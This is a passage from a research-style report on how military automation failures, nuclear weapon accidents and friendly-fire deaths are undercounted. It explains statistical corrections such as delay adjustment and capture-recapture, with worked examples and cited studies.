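This was a much larger number than the public had seen in one place, but the military had already recorded the crashes it included. The Post relied on the services' own investigations and severity classes, so its count, like the official statistics, leaves out small drones whose loss cost too little to qualify and errors that caused no damage. It also cannot include records that the services did not release.

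The count of 418 accidents, which covers several services, also doesn't adjust for hours flown. Drones flew far more at the end of the period than at the start, so the risk per hour could have fallen, as it did for the Predator.

The investigation was more useful for explaining causes because Whitlock could read the narratives behind the categories. In more than a quarter of the worst crashes, pilots had lost their communications link or had trouble with it. The Air Force's three headings don't include one for lost links. In 2009, a crew lost control of an armed Reaper, which flew on across Afghanistan until American fighters shot it down near the Tajik border.

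A lost link does not by itself count as an automation failure. When the signal drops, an autopilot normally takes over and follows a planned route. If it does this correctly and the drone later runs into bad weather, the radio failed but the automation worked. If the planned route leads into a mountain, the case is an automation failure under the wide definition used here. Telling these cases apart requires reading each report.

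### Whether any cause code isolates automation

None of the published categories is specific to automation or software. Air Force Safety defines logistics and maintenance to include deficiencies in design and manufacture as well as repair, so a software fault would be counted in the same category as a badly fitted bolt. An accident in which a confusing display misled the pilot could be classified under operations, as pilot error, or under logistics and maintenance, as a design flaw. The miscellaneous category combines bird strikes, weather and cases with too little information to classify.

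Each mishap also goes where investigators *primarily* attribute it, which forces a choice when causes combine, as they do in most of the canon.

The Navy's public charts are even less useful, because they sort mishaps by type of activity (flight, ground, ship, vehicle) and give no causes. News coverage tends to follow the official split between mechanical failure and human error. Task & Purpose found Air Force reports on 12 Reapers lost in non-combat accidents since 2021, and attributes the losses to mechanical failures, such as a propeller that came off over the Mediterranean in 2024, or to pilot error.

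Investigators use the Defense Department's Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, a long list of codes for the errors people make and the conditions that lead to them. One code is for an automated system that creates an unsafe situation. Investigators can give a mishap several codes, so they could record both a pilot's mistake and the automation that encouraged it. But the safety centers' regular public figures include no total for the automation code. The code would probably also miss some software faults in which no operator played a part, since it belongs to a system about human factors.

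Publishing that total would be an improvement, but the total would depend on investigators applying the code consistently. GAO's 1996 report *Military Aircraft Safety* found that the services had different rules for who convened an investigation and who voted on its findings. It also noted earlier doubts about whether investigators were independent of the command that had the accident. Those rules may well have changed since.

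Congress set up the National Commission on Military Aviation Safety after a series of fatal crashes. In its 2020 report, the commission counted more than 6,000 non-combat aviation mishaps between fiscal 2013 and 2018, which killed 198 people and destroyed 157 aircraft. That is about 1,000 a year, or roughly 20 for every Class A mishap in the recent totals. The commission wanted a joint safety council to set common standards and analyze data from all the services, and the Pentagon now has one.

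In December 2025, GAO found that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps did not routinely share information about hazards and accidents involving the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft that all three fly. If they have trouble sharing information about one aircraft, doing so for automation across hundreds of systems will be harder.

The Pentagon started an Aviation Mishap Task Force in January 2026. In the testimony that Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes, officials described its concerns as maintenance, training, operational risk and the effects of late budgets, and did not mention software or automation. The omission may reflect what causes most accidents or which causes the categories make easy to see.

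### Applying an assumed share to a real total

Without a published share, someone who wants the number of automation failures among American aviation mishaps has to assume one. Here are the results for three assumptions, using the Class A totals for all the services:

| Assumed automation share | Fiscal 2024 (54 mishaps) | Fiscal 2025 (39 mishaps) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 10.8 | 7.8 |
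| 40% | 21.6 | 15.6 |

Using the worse year instead of the better one raises the answer by 38 percent, but using the highest share instead of the lowest multiplies it by eight. Correcting a total by one or two mishaps, as the Navy did, has little effect by comparison. All three shares are invented, but none is absurd, because a narrow definition of software failure would give a much smaller share than a wide one.

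The table also shows that automation failures could increase while total mishaps fall. If automation failures had made up 10 percent of Class A mishaps in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025, they would have risen from 5.4 to 7.8 while the total fell by 28 percent, and nobody could have detected the increase from the published figures.

Reading a small sample of reports would not narrow the range much. If a researcher took 20 mishap reports at random and found that automation had contributed to four, the best estimate would be 20 percent, but the 95 percent interval would run from about 6 to 44 percent, nearly as wide as the range of assumptions in the table. With 20 out of 100, the interval would shrink to 13 to 29 percent, or 7 to 16 mishaps in 2024. Two years of Class A aviation mishaps come to 93 cases, which a small team with full access could review in a few months. The main obstacles are that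 the military keeps many of the best reports confidential and that readers would first have to agree on what counts as automation contributing to a mishap.

Even a perfect answer would cover only failures that caused expensive damage, serious injury or death. Applying the same shares to the commission's roughly 1,000 mishaps a year would give 50 to 400, but there is no particular reason to expect the same shares, since automation might contribute more or less often to minor accidents than to disasters. And if a computer mistakes a friendly jet for a missile but the operator holds fire, the error produces no mishap of any class.

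### The F-16 that was not "friendly fire"

An American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on December 4, 2026, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. In an Associated Press report carried by the Daily News, *‘Incorrect targeting’ cited in US jet crash* (2026), an unnamed US official confirmed that American forces had fired on the jet. Iranian officials had already said that another American aircraft shot it down.

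The same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting" for any engagement of US or allied forces by friendly units. Parnell argued that there was nothing friendly about such incidents and that the forces deserved accurate language. Frank (2026), in *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down*, thought it unclear whether the change was about precision or about how the Pentagon presents its mistakes.

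The old term, "friendly fire", sounds almost harmless, but the new one, "incorrect targeting", makes incidents harder to count. In ordinary English, it could also describe a strike on the wrong building, a missile with bad coordinates or an error by targeting software. Researchers who search future records only for "friendly fire" will miss cases like the F-16, and those who find such cases under "incorrect targeting" may mistake them for failures of a targeting system. Studies that compare friendly fire across wars will need to search for both terms and then read the cases.

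No automation fault has been reported in the loss of the F-16. Officials have not explained how the targeting went wrong or identified the other aircraft, and the investigation is still open. Until it finishes, the F-16 belongs on a list of American aircraft lost to American fire, with its cause marked unknown. A faulty identification system or a misleading display is one of several plausible explanations, but it is too early to count the loss as an automation failure.

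The new label also doesn't determine whether the F-16 will appear in the Air Force's mishap rate. A destroyed fighter easily meets the Class A standard, so the loss will add one to the fiscal 2027 total unless the service treats it as a combat loss rather than a mishap. The Pentagon's instruction on mishaps has separate rules for friendly fire, which call for both safety and legal investigations. Under the instruction as amended in 2019, the services must still send the completed safety investigations to Joint Forces Command, which the Pentagon closed in 2011.

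Similar questions apply to the three American F-15E fighters that Kuwaiti air defenses shot down in March 2026. They could count as three lost aircraft, one incident or no mishaps. The Air Force's figures showed only 11 Class A mishaps by late May, so including or excluding three would change the total by more than a quarter.

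## Two military counts that grew when fuller records were examined

Nobody seems to have gone back through old military records to count automation failures again. Researchers have done this for nuclear weapon accidents and friendly-fire casualties, and in both cases the familiar figure looked very small next to what they found. Neither subject is mainly about automation, but both show how large the gap between a familiar figure and a fuller count can be, and how easy that gap is to misread.

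### Thirty-two nuclear accidents

In September 1980 a Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas. The explosion prompted the Pentagon to draw up a list of accidents, according to Unredacted's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013). The list, the Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980*, describes 32 accidents. The officials who compiled it believed it was complete but allowed that an early accident might have gone unreported.

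They defined an accident (often called a "Broken Arrow") as an unexpected event involving a nuclear weapon or its components that leads to at least one of these results:

- a launch or use that could create a risk of war
- a nuclear detonation
- a fire or non-nuclear explosion in a weapon or radioactive component
- radioactive contamination
- the loss, theft or seizure of a weapon or radioactive component, including dropping it from an aircraft in an emergency
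- a public hazard, "actual or implied"

This definition is a poor guide to how close a bomb came to a nuclear explosion. In *Interview with Eric Schlosser* (Drollette, 2023), Schlosser, a journalist who wrote the 2013 history of these accidents *Command and Control*, said that 16 of the 32 accidents on the list could not have led to a nuclear detonation, for instance because the bomb had no nuclear core. One entry is a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with no bombs aboard, only two cores in carrying cases. Yet lightning could strike a nuclear missile without the event meeting the definition.

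### Twelve hundred weapons

The much larger figure comes from a 1970 study ordered by Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *Author Says Pentagon Underreported Nuclear-Weapon Accidents* (2013), citing Schlosser's book, reports that at least 1,200 weapons were involved in "significant" incidents and accidents between 1950 and March 1968. Schlosser describes the study as part of Sandia's work on abnormal environments, such as the heat of a burning plane. "Significant" is vague, but it presumably covered anything that happened to a weapon that the engineers wanted to know about, whether or not it endangered the public.

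Sandia's figure of 1,200 counts weapons and the Pentagon's figure of 32 counts events, so the ratio of about 38 to 1 doesn't measure how many accidents the Pentagon left out. One event can involve several weapons or none: the official list has a single entry for a bomber that slid into a storage building containing several bombs, and another for the bomber that carried only cores. The two counts also have very different thresholds for inclusion. The difference in dates hardly matters, since only two of the 32 accidents happened after March 1968.

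A secret list from the same period gives a better idea of the events below the official threshold. The Defense Atomic Support Agency's *Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1967), which Schlosser obtained through a Freedom of Information Act request, covers July 1957 to March 1967. By Schlosser's count, it includes about 1,000 accidents and incidents, compared with about 20 on the official list for those years.

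Many of the 1,000 were trivial. In one, a truck hit a parked trailer on a dark road and the bomb on the trailer was undamaged. Several of the "accidents" involved inert training bombs. Some entries also cover more than one event. One covers three separate plane crashes, and another records that a bomb trailer broke away from its truck and that this had happened five other times.

Some entries come close to being automation failures. In the first, a ground crew lowered a training bomb from a plane with its arming wires still attached to the aircraft. The wires pulled out, which started the normal firing sequence at the wrong time, and it ran all the way to the detonators. Schlosser told Drollette that crews at NATO bases had also pulled the arming wires out of real atomic bombs, and that hardly anyone recorded such mistakes. If so, even the list of 1,000 is well short of the total.

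### A closer comparison

The official list had already grown before 1981. Maggelet and Oskins (2014), in *How Many Broken Arrows?*, report that the list went from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977. Very little of the growth came from new accidents.

Maggelet and Oskins also made their own count and found about 66 American accidents. They used a 1957 Pentagon definition that includes major mechanical damage to a weapon even without fire, explosion or contamination. Their figure is a much better comparison than Sandia's because it covers events of roughly the same severity, and it suggests a ratio of about two to one.

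Part of that gap still depends on what counts as an accident. In January 1966, a nuclear warhead separated from a Navy Terrier missile in Florida, fell about eight feet and was dented. The Pentagon listed this as an accident in 1968 and downgraded it to a "significant incident" in 1981, but Maggelet and Oskins count it as an accident again. Some of their other additions have no exact date or place, which makes duplicates harder to rule out.

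At least one omission is hard to explain by the definition. In January 1961, at Lakenheath air base in England, an F-100 fighter dropped its fuel tanks when the pilot started the engine. The fuel caught fire and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the plane, but firefighters put them out before the bomb's conventional explosives went off. The official list omits this accident. Schlosser says this is because overseas accidents are easier to hide. But the list includes a nearly identical accident from January 1959, when an F-100 at a Pacific base dropped its tanks during an engine start and caught fire with a nuclear weapon aboard, so the overseas location isn't enough to explain the omission either.

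Even people responsible for the weapons' safety had trouble getting the records. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a 1959 Sandia study whose author had to extract accident data from reluctant armed services. Schlosser says two of Sandia's leading safety engineers had never seen the list of 1,000 until he showed it to them.

### Where "2 percent" came from

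Military writers long put friendly fire at about 2 percent of casualties. *Friendly Fire*, by the Army doctor Sa'adah (1992), traces the figure to the French general Alexandre Percin, who estimated how many French soldiers their own artillery had hit in the First World War. A 1915 survey of hospitals behind the front had found that French shells caused 2.2 percent of the artillery wounds. Percin applied that percentage to about 3.3 million artillery casualties and got roughly 75,000.

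Percin thought the true figure was far higher than 75,000, but used that number because all sides in a bitter argument would accept it. It covered only artillery, and it came from a survey of hospital patients, which missed soldiers who died before reaching a hospital. The US Army's Infantry School then repeated the figure in a textbook that became central to training for the Second World War, but left out Percin's warning.

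In 1982 an Army officer, Charles Shrader, published a study of friendly fire that began with Percin and concluded that friendly fire caused less than 2 percent of casualties. He had gathered reports of individual incidents, which can prove that friendly fire happened but not what share of all casualties it caused, because nobody had checked the other casualties. He later retracted the estimate and told a reporter that it was unscientific and was just the number that kept coming up. It is therefore not certain how much of Shrader's 2 percent came from Percin's 2.2.

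### The Gulf War and the earlier wars

In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat, or 24 percent. Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to look into the problem, and the resulting report, *Who Goes There* (1993), concluded that the share in earlier wars had been much higher than 2 percent.

Its best evidence was a set of casualty surveys that Sa'adah had brought together, so the two works are not independent evidence. In a casualty survey, investigators examine every casualty in a unit or battle, not just the suspicious ones. James Hopkins, a battalion surgeon in the Pacific and Burma, did this almost alone by keeping a diary of the wounded and interviewing survivors in rest camps. The Army later organized larger surveys with pathologists and weapons specialists.

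Sa'adah adjusted the results to a modern definition of friendly fire, which excludes accidents such as a soldier shooting himself while cleaning a rifle:

| Survey | Casualties | Friendly-fire share of deaths | Friendly-fire share of all casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Georgia and Burma, 1943–44 | 353 | 13% | 14% |
| Bougainville, 1944 | 1,778 | 15% | 12% |
| Vietnam, 1967–69 | 5,993 | 10% (from 500 autopsies) | 11% |
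| Gulf War, 1991 | 613 | 24% | 17% |

The Vietnam figures are the least direct. Sa'adah derived them by counting casualties from four kinds of American weapon that the enemy was very unlikely to have, such as the M16 rifle. Enemy use of captured weapons would inflate the count, but it leaves out grenades and mortars, which both sides used, so it is probably too low overall.

The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that 15 to 20 percent might be normal, which is a little higher than these surveys support. For Bougainville, it quoted 24 percent of deaths, but that figure comes from the quarter or so of the dead whom doctors autopsied. The full survey gives 15 percent. The surveys are strong evidence against 2 percent as a general rule, but they can't establish a new one because they cover only a few units, mostly infantry and often in jungle.

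### Two ways to raise the share

Suppose friendly fire kills *F* soldiers, the enemy kills *E*, and investigators correctly identify a fraction *d* of the friendly-fire deaths, while the rest go down as enemy action. The recorded share is then:

*dF* / (*F* + *E*)

If investigators found every case, friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the Gulf War, or 24 percent. The share would have been 2 percent if the enemy had killed 1,715 Americans instead of 113. It would also have been 2 percent if investigators had identified only three of the 35 friendly fire deaths and counted the other 32 as enemy killings. The percentage alone is not enough to tell these two explanations apart.

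Both effects occurred in 1991. American tanks fired depleted uranium rounds, which left an unmistakable trace in whatever they hit, so nobody could attribute the damage to Iraq. Sa'adah cites an August *Washington Post* headline reporting that the friendly-fire tally had tripled. If the earlier tally was a third of 35, friendly fire's share of the deaths rose from about 8 percent to 24 percent months after the fighting, while the total number of dead stayed the same. Even 35 may be too low, because investigators concentrated on suspicious cases.

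The effect of enemy fire is clearest in an exercise. At the Army's National Training Center in California, soldiers fire lasers at each other and a computer records who hit whom. The data miss some shots, such as when dust blocks a laser, but they identify the shooter far more reliably than records from any war. Yet they put friendly direct fire at 1 percent or more of vehicle losses, far below the Gulf War share. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks one reason is that the soldiers who play the enemy are excellent and "destroy" many vehicles. Patriot's error rate per engagement in 2003 had the same weakness, since it depended on how many missiles Iraq fired.

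The Pentagon also suggested that the 1991 share was high because the war was too short for troops to gain experience. That may have contributed, but Sa'adah found no sign in the surveys that friendly fire declined as soldiers saw more combat.

### Why neither case supplies a multiplier

These comparisons give very different ratios:

| Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Sandia's 1,200 weapons to the official 32 accidents | 38 |
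| Maggelet and Oskins's 66 accidents to the official 32 | 2 |
| Gulf War friendly-fire tally after the 1991 review to the tally before it | 3 |
| Friendly-fire share of casualties on Bougainville to the traditional 2 percent | 6 |

Someone who knew of 20 automation failures could use these ratios to estimate anywhere from 40 to about 750. They would have no good reason to prefer one ratio over another, because each depends on the threshold chosen, what the forms asked, and how hard people looked, all of which would be different for automation.

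When a public list includes only serious nuclear events, the minor ones left out can outnumber them many times over, as the 1,000 entries in the secret list did. The same is probably true of automation failures, most of which do no damage and would not reach even the lowest mishap class. Serious events can also be missing from a public list, as the fire at Lakenheath was.

Friendly fire deaths were undercounted for a different reason. The Army knew that the soldiers were dead but had the cause wrong. Casualty forms had no category for friendly fire, and in Vietnam clerks filed such deaths under headings like "misadventure". Fatal automation failures are likely to be misfiled in the same way, under headings such as pilot error or enemy action.

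Even a corrected friendly-fire total would not show what share of the incidents involved automation. The Office of Technology Assessment describes one 1991 case that clearly did: an American anti-radiation missile lost the Iraqi radar it was tracking and locked onto an American one, wounding two soldiers. The office considers such cases exceptional. Its list also includes an incident in which the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a decoy launched by the battleship USS Missouri and slightly damaged the battleship. The entry omits which weapon the frigate used and whether a person or a computer decided to fire, so the list alone is not enough to classify the incident.

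Secrecy explains only part of the delay in correcting the old figures. Hopkins finished the first casualty survey by 1945, and the Army published it in 1962. According to Sa'adah, by September 1992 no paper on friendly fire had mentioned it or any of the later surveys.

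## Estimating hidden incidents from reporting delays and overlapping lists

Nuclear accidents and friendly-fire deaths became easier to count once people could examine fuller records. Most of the fuller records of automation failures remain closed, so estimating a total means inferring the number of hidden incidents from patterns in the public ones. Statisticians have two standard methods for this. Delay correction uses the time that past incidents took to become public, and capture–recapture uses the overlap between separate lists of incidents. Both are common in public health, where records are incomplete but plentiful, but they are much harder to apply to military automation failures.

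### From the event to the explanation

The disclosure lag is the time between an incident and its first public report. The table shows this lag for 11 incidents, along with the time until the public had some account of the cause. "At most" means an earlier report may exist.

| Date | Incident | Event public after | Cause public after |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 3, 1979 | False radar track of a missile off Oregon | About a year at most | About a year at most |
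| November 9, 1979 | Test data on NORAD's live displays | 2 days | Days, but wrong |
| June 3, 1980 | Faulty NORAD chip | 3 days | 15 days |
| September 26, 1983 | Petrov alarm | 7 to 10 years | 17 years at most |
| July 3, 1988 | USS Vincennes | Same day | Under 6 months |
| February 25, 1991 | Dhahran | Same day | A year at most |
| March 22–23, 2003 | Patriot and the British Tornado | About a day | About a year |
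| August 21, 2017 | USS John S. McCain | Same day | About 2 years for the touch screens |
| January 8, 2020 | Flight PS752 | Same day for the crash, 3 days for Iran's admission | Months |
| December 21–22, 2024 | USS Gettysburg | About a day | About a year |
| Spring 2026 | False intelligence report on a Chinese ship | Several months | Several months |

Eight of the 11 events became public within about three days. The other three, in which nobody died, took between several months and ten years. Explanations, which researchers need before they can count an event as an automation failure, usually took longer, most often about a year.

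The first explanation of an incident can also be wrong. Reporters blamed the November 1979 alarm on a training tape. According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the State Department secretly gave NATO allies a more accurate account within three weeks, on November 28: part of a test tape had been sent out by mistake. A list of failures compiled from newspapers that December would have included the alarm but given the wrong cause.

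### Why recent years look too safe

The table is missing failures that nobody has disclosed yet, such as one from 2024 that will come out in 2040. This gap is called right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) distinguishes it from censoring, in which researchers know about a case but are waiting for its outcome. The MH17 shootdown is a censored case, because the crew has still given no public account of why it fired.

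Right truncation can make failures seem to be getting rarer. In *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026), Razakason, Racek and colleagues measured the effect in a database of armed conflict that adds new reports every week. They downloaded its African records every Sunday for 11 months and noted when each event first appeared. For the week beginning June 17, 2024, the copy from June 30 listed 445 events, while a copy from that December listed 870. Taken at face value, the first count would have looked like a sudden drop in violence.

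The usual correction divides the number of known incidents by the share that should have come out by now. Let *G*(*t*) be the probability that an incident becomes public within *t* years. If *G*(5) is 0.4, four known incidents from five years ago imply about ten. Here is an invented military that has exactly ten failures every year:

| Years since the failures | *G* | Known so far | Known ÷ *G* |
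|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 7 | 10 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 |

The third column makes the military look as if it has become much safer, but the fourth shows no change. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (2023) describes how epidemiologists corrected for delays in this way. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) uses the example of insurers, who have the same problem with accidents that have not yet led to a claim.

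With so few incidents, the corrected number is very uncertain even if *G* is exactly right. If each failure has a 40 percent chance of becoming public within five years, four known failures are consistent with a true total of 4 to 22, at 95 percent confidence.

*G* is also hard to estimate, because right truncation distorts the observed lags. Suppose that half of all failures come out immediately and half after five years. With ten failures a year for ten years, the older half of the period has 25 fast disclosures and 25 slow ones, while the recent half has only 25 fast ones. Fast disclosures then make up 50 of the 75 known cases, or 67 percent, although the true share is 50 percent. The remedy is to estimate long lags only from incidents old enough to have had them, but this further reduces the already very small number of usable military cases.

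### Failures that never come out

The more serious flaw is that researchers can learn *G* only from incidents that became public. If only a fraction *q* of failures ever becomes public, dividing by *G* estimates *q* times the true total. In the example with four known incidents, the estimate of ten is correct if every failure eventually becomes public, but the true number is about 1,000 if only 1 percent ever do. The known incidents and their lags could look the same in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish the two by analyzing the lags.

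Estimating *G* from the table of 11 incidents can badly understate the number of hidden failures. Most of the 11 are well-known cases that killed people or alarmed whole commands, so their reporting lags are a poor guide to how long it takes for a false track that one operator noticed and ignored to become public. Ten of the 11 were public within about a year, which gives a naive estimate of 0.91 for *G*(1). Applying that estimate to last year's known failures would raise their number by only 10 percent.

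Cyberattacks on companies are a closer comparison, because victims often prefer not to disclose them. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, mention a breach at the hotel company Marriott that began in 2014 but became public only in 2018. In the recent months they studied, raw counts of cyberattacks fell, while counts corrected for reporting delays rose. Organizations apparently discovered only 8 to 18 percent of incidents right away, and the rest formed a separate group with much longer delays.

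Sangari and Dallal tested the correction by predicting how many incidents would be known a year later. Predictions made from the data up to December 2017 were too low for the more recent months. Predictions made a year later were generally too high, except for the most recent months. Prediction was difficult partly because the pattern of delays kept changing. The average delay for the faster group rose from under 60 days until early 2016 to about 140 days by early 2018. They note that existing methods can't handle delays longer than any seen so far. Their calculation starts by assuming that every incident as old as the oldest one in the data is already public.

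Military secrecy probably changes more abruptly. The Petrov alarm became public after seven to ten years largely because the Soviet Union was collapsing or had collapsed, so that delay is a poor guide to how long Russia will keep a similar secret today. In the United States, NORAD stopped releasing false-alarm counts after the mid-1980s. If *G*(5) was 0.4 under the old rules and is 0.2 under new ones, four known incidents imply 20 failures instead of ten, but researchers would need years of new disclosures to detect the change.

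Archives cause a further problem by releasing many old secrets at once. Razakason and colleagues excluded similar batches, in which many old events from one country entered the database on the same day. That made sense for studying delays of a few weeks. But the slowest military cases may only ever come out in a batch of declassified papers, and a single decision to open or close an archive can change the reporting delays of dozens of incidents.

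Razakason and colleagues found that deadlier events entered the database sooner, and that events in politically restrictive countries tended to enter it later. A single *G* for all military failures would therefore correct too little for harmless incidents and for those in secretive states.

### Delay correction applied to AI incidents

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for reporting delays in a public collection of civilian AI incidents drawn mainly from news reports. Incidents with self-driving cars took 170 days on average to be reported, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day.

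Self-driving cars allow an unusually good check because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. The news-based collection never had more than four incidents in a month, while California recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If delay were the main problem, shifting one series by a few months should have raised the correlation substantially. The best shift, two months, raised it only to 0.20, which is not statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues therefore ruled out delay as the main reason for the mismatch.

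That result probably applies even more strongly to military failures. Waiting longer reveals incidents that are reported late, but many incidents never appear in the news.

### What two lists reveal about a third group

Capture–recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later count the marked fish in a second catch.

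Suppose one list has *n*₁ incidents, another has *n*₂, and *m* incidents are on both. If the first list caught a random share of all *N* incidents, it should have caught about the same share of those on the second list. That share is *m*/*n*₂, so *n*₁/*N* is roughly *m*/*n*₂, and:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

If one list has 20 incidents, another has 15, and ten appear on both, the estimated total is 30. The lists contain 25 different incidents, so about five are on neither.

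Journalists have used this logic to estimate Russia's hidden war dead. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026) describes a list of 217,808 named dead soldiers that the Russian news outlet compiled with BBC News Russian and volunteers. The second source is Russia's registry of inheritance cases, which includes people who left significant property. Mediazona and another outlet, Meduza, check how many of the named soldiers appear in the registry to estimate how many deaths each inheritance case represents. If half of the named soldiers were in the registry, for example, each case would stand for two deaths.

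They estimate that 352,000 Russian men aged 18 to 59 were killed by the end of 2025. They calculate deaths separately for different age and social groups, because a prisoner who joined the army is less likely to leave property than an older professional soldier. Meduza's *the deadliest year yet* (2025) explains that the completeness of the named list also varies by year and age, so no single multiplier would work.

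The estimate is also right-truncated. About 90,000 of the 352,000 are men whose deaths officials registered at least 180 days late or whom courts declared dead or missing, often because there was no body. The figure for this group stops at mid-2025 because later cases had not had time to appear. It is also less certain than the rest of the estimate. Court records show 86,500 more claims than the prewar level would predict, but Mediazona could be confident of only 61,800 after removing possible duplicates.

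The inheritance registry is useful because a soldier's family applies for an inheritance whether or not a journalist has heard of the death. Lists of automation failures are rarely this independent of news coverage.

### How fame shrinks the estimate

Suppose there have been 100 failures, 10 famous and 90 obscure. Two researchers compile lists separately. Each famous failure has a 90 percent chance of being on each list, and each obscure one has a 5 percent chance. On average, each list contains 9 famous failures and 4.5 obscure ones, or 13.5 in all.

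About 8.3 failures are on both lists, of which 8.1 are famous and 0.2 are obscure. The formula gives 13.5 × 13.5 / 8.3, or about 22 failures in total. The lists already contain about 19 different failures, so the researchers would conclude that they had missed three, when they had missed 81.

Better secrecy makes the estimate smaller. If each obscure failure has only a 0.5 percent chance of being on a list, the estimate falls to 11. With almost all the obscure failures missing from the lists, the method would wrongly suggest that almost none were hidden.

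The surveys counted earlier show the same effect. *Machine Failing* has four main examples and so do Bode and Watts, and they share two, the Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns. The formula gives an estimate of 4 × 4 / 2, or eight automation failures across all armed forces to date. Kania has three examples and Kahn and colleagues have two, both of which are also in Kania, so the estimate from that pair is 3 × 2 / 2, or three.

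These numbers aren't believable, and the lists weren't meant to be complete. But longer lists can have the same bias and still produce a plausible estimate. If two databases of 200 incidents each shared 150, the estimate would be 267 incidents in total, which could still be far too low.

Copying makes the overlap larger still. Ball and Price point out in *Revisiting the analysis of event size bias in the Iraq Body Count* that when one journalist finds a story, others tend to cover it, which biases this sort of estimate downward. Even careful studies often have to use related lists. *Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025), a capture–recapture study of war deaths, used three lists, two of which came from the same health ministry.

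No published study appears to apply capture–recapture to military automation failures or to AI incidents, so these calculations are only illustrations. Applying the method to the two best-known public AI incident databases would probably give too low a total, because they draw on substantially overlapping sources, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026).

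### A secret military log against the press

The Iraq war provides a rare test of how an event's severity affects whether it gets listed. Carpenter, Fuller and Roberts (2013), in *WikiLeaks and Iraq Body Count*, sampled deadly events from leaked US military logs and looked for each one in Iraq Body Count, a public list of killings compiled mainly from the press. They found likely matches for 94.1 percent of events with at least 20 deaths, but only 17.4 percent of events with one death.

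Iraq Body Count did a similar comparison and matched 74 percent of the single deaths. Both studies matched about 95 percent of the largest events, so they agree that the press covers massacres well but differ on how many smaller events it misses. With two lists of 1,000 single killings each, a 17 percent match implies a total of about 5,900, and a 74 percent match implies about 1,350.

The disagreement comes from how to decide whether two records describe the same event. Iraq Body Count matched one of its entries, for 35 unnamed bodies found across Baghdad on a single day, to 27 separate military logs that also add up to 35 bodies. The match might be perfect, partly right or a coincidence. Ball and Price think that Iraq Body Count accepted too many matches of this kind, and that Carpenter and colleagues probably missed some real ones. If so, the true share is between 17 and 74 percent.

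Matching records of automation failures can go wrong, even though the failures have names and dates that should make it easier. Sangari and Dallal treated two cyber records as the same incident if they involved the same company and were no more than a week apart. An equivalent rule for weapons would correctly combine records of the Tornado shootdown, for which authors give three different dates. But it would also wrongly combine the shootdown with an incident two days later in which a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, and NORAD's alarm of June 3, 1980 with the one on June 6.

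One matching error can greatly change the estimate when the overlap is small. If two lists of 15 incidents each have three in common, the estimated total is 75. If the researcher misses one of those three matches, it rises to 113.

### What better lists would need

The simplest remedy is to stratify, or make a separate estimate for each group of similar incidents. In the example with 100 failures, the estimate is 9 × 9 / 8.1 = 10 for the famous group and 4.5 × 4.5 / 0.225 = 90 for the obscure group, which add up to the correct total of 100.

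With an average overlap of 0.225, the two lists would share no obscure failures about 80 percent of the time, and the formula would then require dividing by zero. To expect an overlap of even ten, the researchers would need about 4,000 obscure failures instead of 90. They would also need to group incidents by whatever makes some more likely to be listed. Severity is a reasonable choice, but a harmless incident in a secret system may be much harder to find than an equally harmless one on a ship with a thousand witnesses.

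Stratifying can also help when lists depend on each other. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for these estimates, gives the example of two hospitals. Patients tend to go to the nearer one, so being on one hospital's list affects the chance of being on the other's. Among patients who live in the same place, the lists may be close to independent. Researchers could group military failures by country, service and severity, but each group would then contain very few incidents.

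Another remedy is to find a list that doesn't depend on fame. Only one of the two lists needs to be unbiased, as long as they are independent of each other. Suppose the first list is as biased as before, but the second includes each failure with the same 20 percent chance. The lists then have 13.5 and 20 failures on average, with 2.7 on both, and the estimate is 100.

An inspector general could create such a list by reading the system logs for a random fifth of all days. Capture–recapture would then be unnecessary, because multiplying the 20 failures in the audit by five gives the same answer. The method is more useful when nobody knows what share of failures a list contains. Contractors' records of software faults might work, since engineers log faults to fix them, whether or not they made news. These records would still miss failures that nobody recognized as software faults.

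Unequal listing can also distort comparisons between groups. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) examines ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. One list included 62 percent of the known cases among people who had not deployed, but only 34 percent among those who had. The recorded yearly rates were 0.57 cases per 100,000 for deployed personnel and 0.38 for the others. Correcting for missed cases raised these rates to 0.76 and 0.44, so the gap between the groups was larger than recorded. Listing probably differs much more between American and Russian automation failures, which makes comparisons of the two countries' raw numbers unreliable.

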